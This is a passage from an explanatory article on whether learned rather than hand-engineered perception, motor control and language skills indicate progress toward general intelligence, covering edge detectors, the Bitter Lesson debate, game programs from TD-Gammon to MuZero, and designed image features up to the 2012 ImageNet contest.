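# Learned versus hand-engineered perception, motor control and language as a measure of progress toward general intelligence

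## What it means for a skill to be learned or hand-engineered

A computer program's ability to recognise a face, keep a robot on its feet or translate a sentence can be broadly classed as hand-engineered or learned. In a *hand-engineered* skill, people wrote the rules, control laws or features that the program uses. A feature is a quantity computed from raw input, such as the direction of an edge, that the program uses in later decisions. In a *learned* skill, a training procedure set the details of how the program works from data or practice. Many AI researchers have treated learned skills as the better sign of progress toward general intelligence, meaning a system's ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee. The discussion has mostly concerned perception, motor control and language.

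Whether a skill is learned or hand-engineered depends on where the information that makes it work came from. A program that tells cats from dogs must contain, in some form, information about how cats and dogs differ. A programmer may have typed it in, or a procedure may have extracted it from photographs. Most systems have some of each, because even a system that learns starts with a structure, a way of learning, and perhaps some built-in knowledge. Whatever a system brings to a task before it has any experience of that task is its *prior*.

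### One edge detector, made twice

A very small skill shows the difference. An edge in an image is a place where brightness changes sharply, and in 1968 Irwin Sobel, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleague Gary Feldman presented a way to find edges with a 3-by-3 grid of numbers. The version for vertical edges, as Lumetta and Roy Choudhury (2022), in *Filter Captures Notion of a Vertical Edge*, give it, is:

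```
-1  0  1
-2  0  2
-1  0  1
```

The program centres the grid on a pixel, multiplies each of the nine brightness values underneath by the number on top of it, and adds the products. On an even grey patch, the positive and negative products cancel and the sum is 0. Where the left and middle columns are black (brightness 0) and the right column is white (brightness 1), the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

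Sobel worked out the nine numbers by reasoning, and *作者40年后谈Sobel算子的由来和定义* (Peng, 2014) reprints the note in which he explained how. The eight neighbours of a pixel form four opposite pairs. For each pair, Sobel estimated how steeply brightness changes along the line joining them by dividing the difference in brightness by the distance. He then added the four estimates as vectors. Diagonal neighbours are farther apart, and their line points only partly sideways, so in the horizontal direction they count for half as much as the neighbours directly left and right, which gives the 1s and 2s. To decide whether a point was an edge, the program compared the strength of the result with a threshold that someone had chosen beforehand. Sobel and Feldman tried the operator out and liked how the results looked, but none of the nine numbers came from images.

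Now suppose that nobody knows the numbers. *Training* begins with arbitrary values, called *weights*, and a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output it should produce. A *loss* measures how wrong the current outputs are; a common choice is the squared difference between output and target. The *gradient* gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up by a tiny amount. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats. For the edge detector, with pixels x₁ to x₉ and weights w₁ to w₉, the whole procedure is:

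```
output  = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₉x₉
loss    = (output - target)²
new wₖ  = old wₖ - step × 2 × (output - target) × xₖ
```

All nine weights start at 0, and the first example is the patch with the white right-hand column, whose target is 4. The output is 0, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) × 1 = −8 for each of the three weights over white pixels, and 0 for the other six because their pixels are black. With a step size of 0.1, the three right-hand weights rise to 0.8, which raises the output to 2.4 and reduces the loss to 2.56. A second step raises them to 1.12 and reduces the loss to about 0.41.

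If training continues on this one patch, though, the three weights settle at 1.33 each rather than at Sobel's 1, 2, 1. Both sets add up to 4, so they give the same result on that patch. More varied data fixes this. If we add patches that each have a single bright pixel in a different position, with the Sobel answer as the target, only Sobel's nine numbers bring the total loss to zero. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives a smaller example in *Convolutions for Images*. Its hand-written detector has just two numbers, 1 and −1, and gradient descent reached 1.04 and −0.93 after ten steps from a random start.

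In both versions of the exercise, the targets came from the hand-written detector, so the information still originated with a person and reached the weights indirectly. Serious uses of training do not copy a hand-written detector. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes networks that learn to name the object in a photograph from labelled examples. The first layer of such a network typically learns to detect edges at particular orientations. The labels name only objects, so the information about edges comes from the pictures. Researchers then measure the network on a *test set* of images not used in training, to check for *generalization*, which is success on cases that differ from those the system was built for or trained on.

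A network's weights alone don't show whether they were learned or set by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how a trained image-recognition network detects curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand to work the same way. The hand-set neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations roughly as the learned ones did. Determining whether a skill was learned therefore requires looking at its history, which in this case is mixed because the researchers took their design from a network that had learned it.

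### Degrees of learning

At the hand-engineered extreme, people write all the rules. In the 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks tells a program that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, from which it can conclude that Fluffy is a mammal. The program works just as well when he replaces "cat" with "g0537" throughout, because only the people who use it connect the symbol to actual cats.

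When a classifier is trained on hand-designed features, only a small part of the skill is learned. People decide what to measure in the image, and training sets how much weight each measurement gets. The classifier answers yes if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. LeCun and colleagues point out that two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog, in different poses can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose. A simple classifier cannot distinguish the two animals using pixels alone, so the designer still has the hard task of inventing features that ignore pose but separate dog from wolf.

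Convolutional networks learn those features as well. They consist of many layers of small grids much like Sobel's, and training sets the numbers in every one. People still supply the architecture, in which each unit takes input from a small patch and the same grid slides over the entire picture. This design builds in human knowledge about images, namely that a shape that can appear in one corner can appear anywhere.

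*End-to-end* training removes any hand-written stage between raw input and final output. Some older object detectors learned their features but relied on hand-written code to clean up the results. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes detectors in which a second network does this cleanup, so that engineers can train the whole system as one piece. Designers still choose the data and the loss. They also write the learning rule, but the paper counts this as part of the learning approach.

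The most recent step depends on *pretraining*, broad training on a large body of data before any particular task. A pretrained language model can often take up a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Veo 3, a Google DeepMind video generator that nobody had trained to detect edges. They gave it photographs and asked it in words to turn the edges into black outlines and fade everything else. With the best of ten attempts counted for each image, Veo 3 scored 0.77 on a standard measure of agreement with human-drawn edges, against 0.90 for a specialised detector. Veo 3 scored lower partly because it outlined foliage and tyre profiles that the human annotators had skipped.

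People still wrote the prompts in this experiment, however, and the wording mattered a great deal. In a separate test on completing symmetrical patterns, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Picking the best of ten attempts also requires someone who already has the right answer.

General models have since overtaken some specialists. In *segmentation*, the task of marking which pixels belong to which kind of thing, *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports that a model built on an image generator scored 69.9 on street scenes, against 65.2 for the specialist SAM 3. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026), one model built on a video generator matched or beat dedicated systems on a range of visual tasks, and needed between 7 and 500 times less training data than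 some of them. Depth estimation is a partial exception. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), specialists still recovered sharper geometry than general image generators did without adaptation. But SAM 3 and the depth specialists are learned systems too, so these results compare broad learning with narrow learning, and a skill can evidently be fully learned without being general.

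### Why perception, movement and language

Brooks recounts in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* that in 1961 a program by James Slagle, a doctoral student, did better than MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam. Progress on seeing and grasping was much slower. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard or impossible to get them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. This contrast, known as *Moravec's paradox*, was still evident in the 1990s, when a computer beat the world chess champion but a person had to move the pieces for it.

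Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing and moving were refined over hundreds of millions of years and are largely unconscious, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort. A more practical explanation is that programmers cannot fully write down how to see or move. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares programming a robot to explaining the violin to a beginner. Even an expert's instructions are only a starting point, because the skill lies beyond what people can observe in themselves. On this view, machines can learn such skills from data even though the skills are hard to program. The company further trained a pretrained robot model on household chores, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, with under nine hours of data for most of them. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average,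 while a comparison model without the robot pretraining never succeeded.

Progress has nevertheless been uneven. Fortune (2025) reported in December that speakers at its conference had warned that robots can do backflips, but many still struggle with stairs or a glass of water.

Language also fits Moravec's pattern, though his sentence doesn't mention it, since small children pick it up without grammar lessons. Brooks quotes an example from the researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus. Someone sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out, and reports that "it" had a hole. Every listener takes "it" to be the carrot because of what they know about pins and carrots, not because of a rule of grammar. There are so many facts of this kind that nobody has managed to write them all down.

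In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as deciphering lost scripts. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and ignoring them leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which are bound to look like a paradox. Narayanan adds that people often cited computer vision as an example, but stopped after deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012.

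This is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting. It does less to weaken the narrower historical claim that programmers struggled for decades to hand-write programs that could see, move and talk, while they succeeded with calculus and chess. The vision example even supports that claim, because the advance in 2012 came from a change of method. Bengio and colleagues report that a trained network nearly halved the error rate in that year's ImageNet contest, which involved sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and that vision researchers rapidly gave up their hand-engineered approaches.

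### Two forms of the criterion

From this history people have drawn a criterion for judging progress, and it comes in two forms that are easy to run together.

The *comparative form* of the claim is that, for any single skill, a learned version is better evidence of general ability than an equally good programmed one. If two robots fold shirts equally well, but one follows motions that an engineer scripted and the other learned from practice, the second is supposed to be more impressive, roughly because it might learn something else by the same process.

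The *progress form* is the claim that the share of learned skills, across the whole collection, tracks progress toward general intelligence. This is much stronger than the comparative form and does not follow from it. A company could train a separate network for each of a thousand household chores. The share of learned skills would be 100%, but none of the networks could do a chore outside that set. Conversely, an engineer who adds a hand-written calculator to a broadly capable model lowers its share of learned skills without making it less capable. The progress form also requires a way to count skills and to score cases like Veo 3's edge detection, where the ability came from video data but people supplied the instructions that elicited it.

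## Why learning is taken as a sign of general intelligence

An early source of the comparative form of the criterion is the mathematician Alan Turing's (1950) estimate of how long people would take to write a program that could play the imitation game. In this game, which he proposed, a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he wanted a faster method because sixty people working at that pace would need some fifty years, if they threw nothing away.

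Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that something like it would be easy to program. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Since a reward carries very little information, the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. Turing had tried the idea on one simple machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

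He also observed that the teacher of such a machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it, whereas someone who writes an ordinary program aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The modern argument grows out of this difference. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. When people write a program for a task, it works because they understood the task. Its success is mainly evidence of their understanding.
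2. When a program learns a task, a training procedure has extracted what the program needs from data or practice. Its success is evidence that the procedure works.
3. The same procedure may be able to acquire other skills without anyone writing new code for them.
4. General intelligence includes handling tasks that the makers did not foresee, and nobody can write code for a task they have not foreseen.
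5. So a learned skill is better evidence of general intelligence than an equally good programmed one.

Most of the dispute is about the word "may" in step 3. When a training procedure is closely fitted to one task, its success there gives little reason to expect success on others. Logic alone doesn't settle how widely a training procedure will work, and defenders of step 3 have mostly appealed to the history of the field.

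### The historical case

The best-known version of this argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019). He argued that over 70 years the most effective methods had been general ones that could make use of more and more computation. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a domain into a program, which helped at first but later stalled. The breakthrough then came from people who instead scaled up learning and search (working through many possible sequences of moves or choices). Sutton's main examples were chess and Go, and he saw the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

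Sutton argued that built-in knowledge gets in the way because people have limited time and grow attached to an approach, and because hand-written knowledge complicates programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. His argument rested on the view that space, objects and other agents are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

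Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described a similar pattern and tied it to generality. In his account, researchers first try to program a whole skill. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let a learning algorithm combine them. Eventually, with enough data and computation, the entire system is learned. The learned system often performs better and is easier to apply to new problems, which is step 3 stated as a historical generalization.

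Clune then extended the trend to the design of learning systems. An "AI-generating algorithm" would find its own network architectures, learning rules and training environments, and so produce general AI with far less human design. There was some precedent for finding architectures this way, because in 2019 an architecture that an algorithm had found held the record on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest. Clune also pointed to evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence from scratch. He was very unsure that his approach would produce general AI before conventional engineering did, and he acknowledged that researchers might still have to supply some of the parts.

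The appeal to evolution depends on counting evolution as a kind of learning. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already rejected this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that evolution is a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge, and that if "learning" covered all change over time, rock formations would learn too.

### What a passed test is worth

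Some made-up numbers show how the argument works as an inference. Suppose that before any test we give a system a 0.2 probability of being general, and that a general system would pass the test with probability 0.9. Let *f* be the probability that a narrow system passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is general, given that it passed, is:

```
P(general | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

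f = 0.6:   0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 0.27
f = 0.1:   0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69
```

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 are general and 80 are narrow, and 18 of the general ones pass a test. If people can hand-code narrow programs that pass 60% of the time, 48 narrow systems also pass, so a pass is only weak evidence of generality. If only 10% of the narrow systems pass, there are 8 of them, and most of the systems that pass are general.

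To be better evidence of generality, the test must be harder to pass without it, and refusing hand-coded entries is one way to make it harder. Raising the pass rate among general systems hardly helps. Even if they all passed, a 60% pass rate among narrow systems would keep the probability that a passing system is general at 0.29.

But this argument works only if narrow *learned* systems also fail the test. If a company can train a network on that one test until it passes 60% of the time, *f* returns to 0.6 and the probability to 0.27, even though nobody wrote a rule. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how broad the training was, which calling a system "learned" does not specify.

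### Taking human knowledge out of game programs

Board games are the clearest example of this because their scores are objective and developers removed human knowledge from the programs piece by piece over about 25 years.

Most game programs depend on an *evaluation function*, a formula that rates how good a position is for one side. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. After each move the network estimates the expected result. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 one move later, the 0.5 was probably too low, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. The rule is:

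```
change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + ...)
```

The weights are *w*, the estimate at move *t* is *Yₜ*, and ∇*Yₜ* is the gradient of that estimate. The step size α is small. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a change in the estimate also corrects estimates from earlier in the game. The rule contains nothing specific to backgammon.

Tesauro trained his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, with and without expert knowledge. One network received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games and also used hand-made features. When he added those features to the new network's input, it surpassed every previous backgammon program. Expert knowledge still helped, but the program also arrived at judgments that no expert had supplied and that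 are hard to attribute to the programmer's own understanding. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, top players tried it, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

Step 3 held up less well, because the learning rule was not specific to any game but turned out to suit backgammon much better than others. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver noted that, despite several attempts, nobody had repeated Tesauro's backgammon success in Othello, Go or chess. Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped. They push the program into varied positions, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions. In chess, a small difference can turn a win into a loss.

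In chess, meanwhile, people were still writing most of the knowledge in by hand. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine's evaluation function, which had about 8,000 features, most of them created and tuned by hand. One table rated rooks by their column, whether an enemy pawn blocked it, and how well enemy pieces guarded its far end. Grandmasters prepared some 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards moves that strong players had favoured. Deep Blue also searched an average of 126 million positions a second. Learning played a very small part. An automatic tool found that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, and the team raised them.

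This treatment did not work for Go, a game so subtle that, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind first beat a Go world champion, therefore began by learning from thousands of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives AlphaGo Lee an Elo rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, a rating of 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means about a 75% chance of winning.

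AlphaZero took the method beyond Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, Go and shogi, or Japanese chess. A network takes in a position and returns a probability for every move and a predicted result. *Monte Carlo tree search* then plays out simulated lines from the position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. After 800 simulations during training, the search tends to favour better moves than the network did alone, so training makes the network imitate the search and predict who won:

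```
loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term compares the actual result *z* with the prediction *v*. The second is smallest when the network's probability *pₐ* for each move *a* matches the share πₐ that the search gave that move. The last keeps the weights θ from growing large. A better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

Earlier chess programs had also learned from games, but from inputs that people had designed. NeuroChess, for example, used 175 hand-made features and won 13% of its games against a standard program. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, the layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the randomness in its play) and a limit on the length of games. They left out a technique from AlphaGo Zero that relied on a Go board looking the same after rotation or reflection.

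Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues then removed most of the rules as well in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). During its search, AlphaZero used a perfect simulator to determine where each move led, which moves were legal and whether the game was over. The new program, MuZero, instead learned to predict the reward, the best moves and the likely result after a hypothetical action. Its internal state did not have to resemble a board. MuZero still used the rules to exclude illegal moves in the game's current position. With the same approach, it also learned 57 Atari video games from the images on the screen.

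| Program | What people supplied | What the program learned from | Measured strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw input | Rules, board contents | 200,000 games against itself | About equal to Neurogammon | Tesauro |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | The same, plus expert features, a short search and a formula for doubling the stakes | Games against itself | Lost by 1 point over 40 games to a former world champion | Tesauro |
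| Deep Blue | Rules, search, about 8,000 features, opening book, endgame tables | Almost nothing; a few weights | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 | Campbell and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Lee | Rules, tree search, hand-made features | Human games, then games against itself | Elo 3,739 | *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, tree search, board symmetries | Games against itself | Elo 5,185 | *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* |
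| AlphaZero | Rules, tree search, board layout | Games against itself | Chess, against Stockfish: 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses. Shogi, against Elmo: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses. Go, against a three-day AlphaGo Zero: 60 wins, 40 losses | Silver and colleagues |
| MuZero | Tree search, board layout or screen images, legal moves in the current position | Its own play | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go; beat the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games | Schrittwieser and colleagues |

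The programs in the table used more computation as they used less human knowledge, so the table doesn't quite show that human knowledge makes programs weaker. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games, and its Go opponent had trained for three days rather than 40. Silver and colleagues thought some of the traditional chess techniques would probably have made AlphaZero even stronger. Closer comparisons give mixed results. Expert features improved TD-Gammon, but the AlphaGo Zero team found that training on human expert games eventually produced a much weaker Go player than self-play did.

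The removals matter more because they change what can be inferred from the program's strength. Deep Blue's play reflected, in large part, what grandmasters and engineers knew about chess. AlphaZero's developers did not tell it which legal moves are good, so its skill at choosing among them must have come from the procedure. The procedure also worked on three games with almost identical settings, as step 3 predicts, which TD-Gammon's method had not managed. *Learning to Play* treats AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong, after decades in which game-specific programming had worked well.

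### Narrow learners and general tools

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the one that plays chess cannot play Go. Marcus pointed out that changing the size of the board, or setting a new goal such as losing on purpose, might require training from scratch. A person who plays Go can adapt to either change and can also answer questions about the position, such as whether it is symmetrical. Clune, who favors learning, argued that self-play can produce superb Go players, but that a program trained only on Go will never learn to drive or write poetry, however long the training continues.

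These learned systems are narrow, which shows that a training procedure can be general even when the systems it produces are not. AlphaZero's chess network can no more play shogi than Deep Blue could, but AlphaZero's developers, unlike Deep Blue's, could use the same procedure to produce a shogi player with little extra work. This supports the comparative form of the criterion, but only as a claim about the procedure and the people running it, who still had to choose the next game and write down its rules.

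A technique can also be general without being learned. People wrote tree search by hand, and it is about as general as any technique in the field. In a survey of game programs, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer noted that many search techniques pioneered in these programs had become standard in other areas. Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that planning methods are used in logistics and in designing chemical syntheses.

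Sutton always named search alongside learning, and his first example in "The Bitter Lesson" was Deep Blue, which had learned almost nothing. He separates methods that contain knowledge of a particular domain from methods that don't, which is different from separating learned methods from hand-engineered ones. He would favor a hand-written search procedure, but arguably not a network that has learned only the value of rooks. The bitter lesson therefore doesn't support favoring skills simply because they are learned.

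### Whether the engineering has gone or only moved

Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity was still present in these systems, but in different parts of them. People design the convolutional structure of image networks, choose the architecture and training regime, collect enormous datasets and use labels to encode what they want the system to learn. Brooks considered it "sleight of hand" to call the result a triumph over human design.

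One of his examples was a network trained for driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, because stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to recover an object's true colour from the camera's pixels. He argued that creating a huge dataset to teach it this would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly would. He added that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain needs 20, and that the growth in computing power that Sutton relied on was slowing down.

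Brooks is right about the facts, and Turing would have agreed with him. In Turing's plan, the experimenter tries one child machine after another and keeps the better ones, a process Turing compared to natural selection. Human judgment was therefore part of the method from the beginning. The question is whether it matters where the human work goes.

This matters a great deal for step 3. The Deep Blue team's work on the value of a rook on an open column was no help with shogi, whereas the AlphaZero team's work on a network and a training method served three games. The argument depends on this shift of effort from individual skills to a shared procedure. Brooks's objection keeps its full force wherever every new task needs a new dataset, new labels and a new architecture, because developers are then still working on each skill separately, as they did when they wrote the rules. Board games favor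 learning systems because the rules make it possible to generate unlimited practice and score it automatically. Tesauro had already warned that this advantage would be missing in areas such as finance.

A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested a middle position, in which designers build in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not right ones. The reader said it was not at all obvious how to do this, and expected that the best systems would always combine some knowledge engineering with large-scale learning.

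Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, disputed Sutton's account of Deep Blue as a victory of massive search over human knowledge. He called the chess computer a hybrid because it also used thousands of expert features. The builders' account supports him. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they judged its search acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which used those features. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so comparing the two matches doesn't show whether knowledge or speed made the difference. Either way, Deep Blue is a poor example of a system that leaves out human knowledge.

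Nielsen also complained that the word "ultimately" is uninformative. He guessed, though he admitted he had no evidence, that an AlphaZero built in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Plenty of valuable software doesn't depend on learning at all. People write operating systems by hand, and he argued that human insight has brought far more progress in factoring large numbers than faster chips have.

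These points weaken Sutton's essay as advice on how to spend a research budget. He concedes that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, and suggests that massively more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. But in his own example of Go, the change came 20 years later than in chess. The same points weaken the argument from learning to generality less. According to that argument, hand-written software is weaker evidence of what the machine could do next. This can be true even if hand-written software is useful and improves quickly, so a good operating system is no evidence against it.

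Marcus's objection is more precise than either of these, because he lists what AlphaZero had before it played. He treats any agent's abilities as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would start with very little in the way of algorithms and no representations or knowledge. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero tree search, a convolutional network suited to the board, the structure of the board and the rules, although its team had described it as starting *tabula rasa*. Marcus suspected that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari games, which had much less built in, would have failed at Go, and he concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from the extra structure. He added that success at Go, chess and shogi justifies expecting success only at similar games, in which two players see everything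 and chance has no role.

Marcus had written that the AlphaZero family had no capacity to learn the rules of a game, and that DeepMind had reported no results for it outside board games, even on Atari. Within two years, MuZero could learn the rules, and DeepMind had reported results for it on Atari. The rest of his criticism has held up well, because MuZero kept the tree search. Its developers also made adjustments by hand. They ran 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari, and in chess they extended the network's input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly.

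Sutton could reply that tree search is the kind of general method he would build in. That is a fair answer for his purposes, but it is less useful to someone who wants to use "learned" as the measure. MuZero learns to judge chess positions and moves, but the procedure it uses to explore them is hand-engineered, so counting learned skills poses the same difficulty as it does with Veo 3's edge detection.

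By 2026 the two camps had moved closer together. A retrospective on Sutton's essay at the economics site Econlib concluded that results in games, language and vision had confirmed his claim about scale, but that people were now using their insight to guide systems that learn rather than to encode intelligence directly. One reader objected that a call for better learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson, and that the leading laboratories were also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, machines will take over some of the human work that Brooks saw shifting from one task to another, which is close to what Clune had proposed.

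## Perception: from designed features to learned ones

AlphaZero's developers could give it the exact position of every piece. A camera supplies only a grid of brightness values, from which a program has to work out that the image shows a bicycle. Until about 2012, most successful image-recognition programs used features designed by people and a fairly simple classifier trained on those features.

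### Counting edge directions

The most widely used designed features were histograms of edge directions. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform, 1999) uses them to describe the area around a distinctive point, so that a program can find the same point in another photograph. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients, 2005) computes them across a whole window of the image, and was originally used to detect pedestrians. Both methods work because edge directions in a small area change much less than raw brightness when the light changes or an object shifts slightly.

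Here is a patch of 16 brightness values with a dark left half and a bright right half, brightest at the top:

```
10  10  80  80
10  10  40  40
10  10  40  40
10  10  40  40
```

For each of the four inner pixels, the program subtracts the left neighbour from the right one and the lower neighbour from the upper one. The two differences make an arrow pointing towards the brighter side.

| Inner pixel | Right minus left | Upper minus lower | Length of arrow | Direction |
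|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 30 | 0° |
| Upper right | 40 − 10 = 30 | 80 − 40 = 40 | √(30² + 40²) = 50 | 53° |
| Lower left | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 30 | 0° |
| Lower right | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 30 | 0° |

The program then sorts the arrows by direction into eight bins of 45° each and adds up the lengths in each bin. The bin from 0° to 45° gets 30 + 30 + 30 = 90, the next gets 50, and the other six stay at 0. Finally, the program divides each total by the length of the vector formed by all eight, √(90² + 50²) ≈ 103, so 90 becomes 0.87 and 50 becomes 0.49.

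If a lamp adds 20 to every pixel, the differences stay the same, and so does the histogram. If a longer exposure doubles every pixel, the totals rise to 180 and 100, but the division brings them back to 0.87 and 0.49. The program needs no training to handle these changes in lighting, because its designer chose arithmetic that cancels them out.

SIFT describes each point with a 4-by-4 grid of histograms of edge directions. Each histogram has 8 bins, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers per point. SIFT measures every angle relative to the strongest direction nearby, so rotating the photograph changes these numbers little. It also caps each number at 0.2 and rescales, because light on a curved surface can make a few edges misleadingly strong. The designer borrowed the tolerance for small shifts from a model of neurons in the visual cortex, and chose the cap and the 4-by-4 grid by experiment.

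The HOG pedestrian detector converts a window of 64 by 128 pixels into 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier bases its answer on a weighted sum of these numbers, and training on pictures with and without pedestrians sets only the weights.

Learning had a larger role in the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones presented in 2001, where training chose the features from a set that people had designed. Each feature is the total brightness of one rectangle minus that of its neighbours, which picks up, for example, that the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks below them. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows well over 100,000 such features. A training procedure called AdaBoost repeatedly picked the one that best separated faces from other things, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier picks had got wrong. The detector used about 6,000 features, and it was fast enough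 for live video because it discarded most windows after checking only a few features.

### Training the features as well

A convolutional network begins with much the same operations. If we apply Sobel's vertical-edge grid to the patch above, the four inner pixels give 160, 160, 120 and 120. The network replaces any negative results with 0, then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, here 160. Like the histogram, this *pooling* records that there is an edge and discards its exact position.

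The network differs in that training sets the numbers in its grids and it repeats these steps several times. Grids in the second layer work on the results of the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges such as corners, and later layers can respond to wheels or ears. The last layer gives every category a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. If a picture shows a bicycle and the network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. *Backpropagation* uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the last layer to find how much each weight affects this loss. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together, without anyone specifying what the middle layers should detect.

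The best-known network of this kind is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. It had 60 million weights in five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The annual ImageNet contest was good for comparing the two approaches because every team had the same data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, and had people label each one with one of 1,000 categories. Teams received over a million labelled pictures for training and a set of unlabelled test pictures, and sent their answers to a server for scoring. Under the usual measure,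 *top-5 error*, an entry could name five categories for each picture and was wrong only if none was correct.

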